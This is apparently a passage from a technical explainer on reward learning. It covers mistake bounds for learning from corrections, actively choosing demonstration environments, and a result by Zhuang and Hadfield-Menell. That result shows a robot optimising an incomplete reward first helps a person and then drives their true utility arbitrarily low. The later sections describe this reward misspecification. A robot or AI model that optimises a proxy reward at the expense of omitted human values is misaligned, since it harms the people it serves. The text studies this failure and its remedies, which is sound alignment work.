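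3. Replace the remaining half with the smallest ellipsoid that encloses it, and continue.

With d weights between −1 and 1, the learner makes at most 2d(d + 1) log(4√d/ε) mistakes, whatever the order of the tasks. For the highway simulator's fifteen features and ε = 0.1 in the paper's scaled units, the bound is about 2,400 mistakes. This is pessimistic, but Amin and colleagues also prove that for any algorithm, the number of mistakes on some sequence of tasks grows in proportion to d log(1/ε). If the person gives single trajectories instead of whole policies, the learner has to collect a batch of mistakes before each update, and the bound is larger.

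The guarantee limits the learner's mistakes even if the learner never finds the true weights. The learner may not discover a preference that all the available policies satisfy equally, such as the driver's enjoyment of sunshine. If that preference matters in a later task, the person's correction supplies the missing information.

The proof works only if the true weights stay inside the ellipsoid, which is impossible if the features can't express the reward. Suppose the learner sees only speed and starts with a weight range of −1 to 1, and the only roads are the back street and the main road. After one correction in the first town, the range is −1 to 0, centred at −0.5. In the second town, the learner takes the back street, and the correction raises the lower end to −0.5, which moves the centre to −0.25. The next correction moves the centre to −0.125. The centre never becomes positive, so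 the learner makes the same mistake on every trip.

For one weight and ε = 0.1, the bound allows 14 mistakes. A fifteenth would show that no weight fits or that the driver is not optimal. A learner that stored the full inequalities would detect this after two mistakes, because the first correction implies that the weight is below −0.1 and the second implies that it is above 0.1.

### Choosing where to demonstrate

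Corrections come only after mistakes, which may be harmful. A learner could instead ask for demonstrations in a varied set of environments before anyone relies on it. Amin and Singh studied this for a demonstrator that always acts optimally. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) gives a method for soft-optimal demonstrators and rewards that are weighted sums of known features.

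For each environment, the method computes a matrix that measures how strongly the demonstrator's policy responds to changes in the weights. If the policy doesn't respond to changes in some direction, such as potential shaping, that direction cannot be learned from that environment. The sum of the matrices from the environments already visited measures how much the learner knows about each direction. The method first visits every environment in turn to get a rough estimate of the weights. It then repeatedly requests a demonstration in the environment whose matrix is largest relative to what the learner already knows, and refits the weights.

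After this first phase, the largest loss over the available environments falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations. The rate depends on the number of directions the learner can identify, not on the number of environments. In an environment outside the set, the bound on the loss includes an extra term for directions that none of the available environments reveal. More demonstrations in the available environments can't reduce this term.

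In one experiment, each learner received 100 trajectories from a set of ten environments with 20 states and five actions. Villin and colleagues then measured each learner's largest loss over 1,000 unseen environments. Some sets were uniform, with all pairs of environments differing by similar amounts, and others were uneven, with some environments much more unusual than others.

| Learner | Loss × 100, uniform sets | Loss × 100, uneven sets |
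|---|---|---|
| Active choice from the start | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Active choice after a first phase | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Each environment in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Reward learned in one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Actions copied in one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |

Variety mattered more than active choice in the uniform sets, and active choice helped mainly in the uneven ones. In the last two rows, a reward learned in a single environment did worse in new environments than copying the demonstrator's actions, even though the learner had every feature it needed.

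In a test with 100 mazes, a learner that actively chose mazes from the start needed 20 trajectories to reach the same loss as one that visited the mazes in turn and used 100 trajectories. The active learner often chose mazes where the demonstrator could not reach any goal. The demonstrator wanders at random in these mazes, which shows that no reachable cell is worth more than another.

An appendix to the paper considers demonstrators who don't follow the true reward exactly. It assumes that their behaviour is soft-optimal for some nearby reward that the learner can express, and that this reward is the same in every available environment. This covers a person who is slightly mistaken about the goal, or whose choices are noisier than the learner assumes. The bound on the learner's loss then gains a term proportional to the demonstrator's own shortfall, which more demonstrations do not remove.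 The appendix still assumes the true reward is a weighted sum of the known features, so it doesn't cover a missing feature.

The method wouldn't protect the learner that sees only speed. The two towns offer the same speeds, so their matrices are identical and the learner has no reason to visit both. The guarantee's extra term is zero for the second town, even though the actual loss there is as large as possible. A teacher who suspects that quietness matters has to choose the second town for the learner.

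Demonstrations from both towns would at least expose the problem. When the only choices are the back street and the main road, a soft-optimal driver takes the main road 27% of the time in the first town and 73% in the second. If the learner fits a single weight to equal numbers of demonstrations from each town, the best weight is zero, which predicts 50% in both. The learner still has no useful reward, but the poor fit shows that it should not reuse the one it learned in the first town.

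### Optimising an incomplete reward

The learner in the second town does harm because one weight has the wrong sign. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) shows that leaving out features can be harmful even when the reward changes in the right direction with every feature it includes. In the paper's model, a person values several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. A robot's reward increases with some of these attributes and omits at least one. Resources are limited, so beyond some point the robot can increase one attribute only by reducing another.

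If the robot's optimisation settles on a final state, every attribute omitted from its reward ends at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could reduce it slightly and use the freed resources to increase an attribute that it is rewarded for.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that optimizing any incomplete reward eventually drives true utility below any chosen level if two conditions hold. First, for any level of utility, the feasible states that reach it must form a bounded set. Loosely, this means that going far enough in any direction leads to something impossible or bad, typically because of diminishing returns. Second, the minimum of some omitted attribute must be low enough. If the first condition fails, there is some incomplete reward that need not have this effect.

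Suppose the true utility is −exp(−x) − exp(−z), where x + z is at most 0, and we reward the robot only for x.

| x | z | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1 | −3.1 |
| 0 | 0 | −2.0 |
| 1 | −1 | −3.1 |
| 3 | −3 | −20.1 |
| 5 | −5 | −148.4 |

The robot first improves the person's situation and then makes it steadily worse. If z could not fall below −1, utility would never drop below −3.1. With a linear utility such as x + 2z and the same limit on resources, the first condition fails. The robot then does unlimited harm if its reward omits z, or unlimited good if its reward omits x.

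Only some of this carries over to rewards learned from demonstrations. The learned reward still omits things that the true reward depends on, and in many tasks these still compete for resources with the things it includes. But the loss cannot be unlimited in a task with finitely many states and a discount factor below 1, because such a task has a worst possible return. The assumption about direction can also fail, since omitted-variable bias can reverse the sign of a weight. The learner then does harm from the first step, without the initial improvement shown in the table. The model also assumes that the robot fully optimises its reward. A feature-matching learner doesn't do this in the environment where it was taught, because it stops at the demonstrator's level, but in a new environment it has no demonstration to match and has to optimise.

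Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two remedies, assuming that the utility is concave and the limit on resources is convex. One is for the robot to keep all the omitted attributes at their current values. If its reward is the true utility with those values filled in, every gain in reward is also a gain in true utility. This requires the robot to protect attributes that nobody has listed.

The other remedy is for the person to update the reward at regular intervals, each time including the attributes that currently matter most relative to the resources they require. This guarantees improvement for a while if the robot wastes no resources and changes the world slowly compared with the rate of updates. If the robot might waste resources, the only safe course in the worst case is to switch it off immediately. Combining the two remedies, by including the most and least valuable attributes in the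 reward at each update, leads to the best possible state.

The first remedy can backfire with a learned reward, because keeping quietness constant turns the first town into the second, where the learner's weight on speed has the wrong sign. The remedy works in the model because the person writes down the value of speed with quietness held fixed. The learner's weight on speed also includes the value of the quietness that usually accompanied it.

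Regular updating is more promising. In each town, some weight on speed leads the learner to the right road, so it can behave well if it discards its old weight and learns from new demonstrations whenever the relationship between speed and quietness changes. But the learner can't observe that change, so someone who can hear the traffic has to tell it when to relearn the weight.
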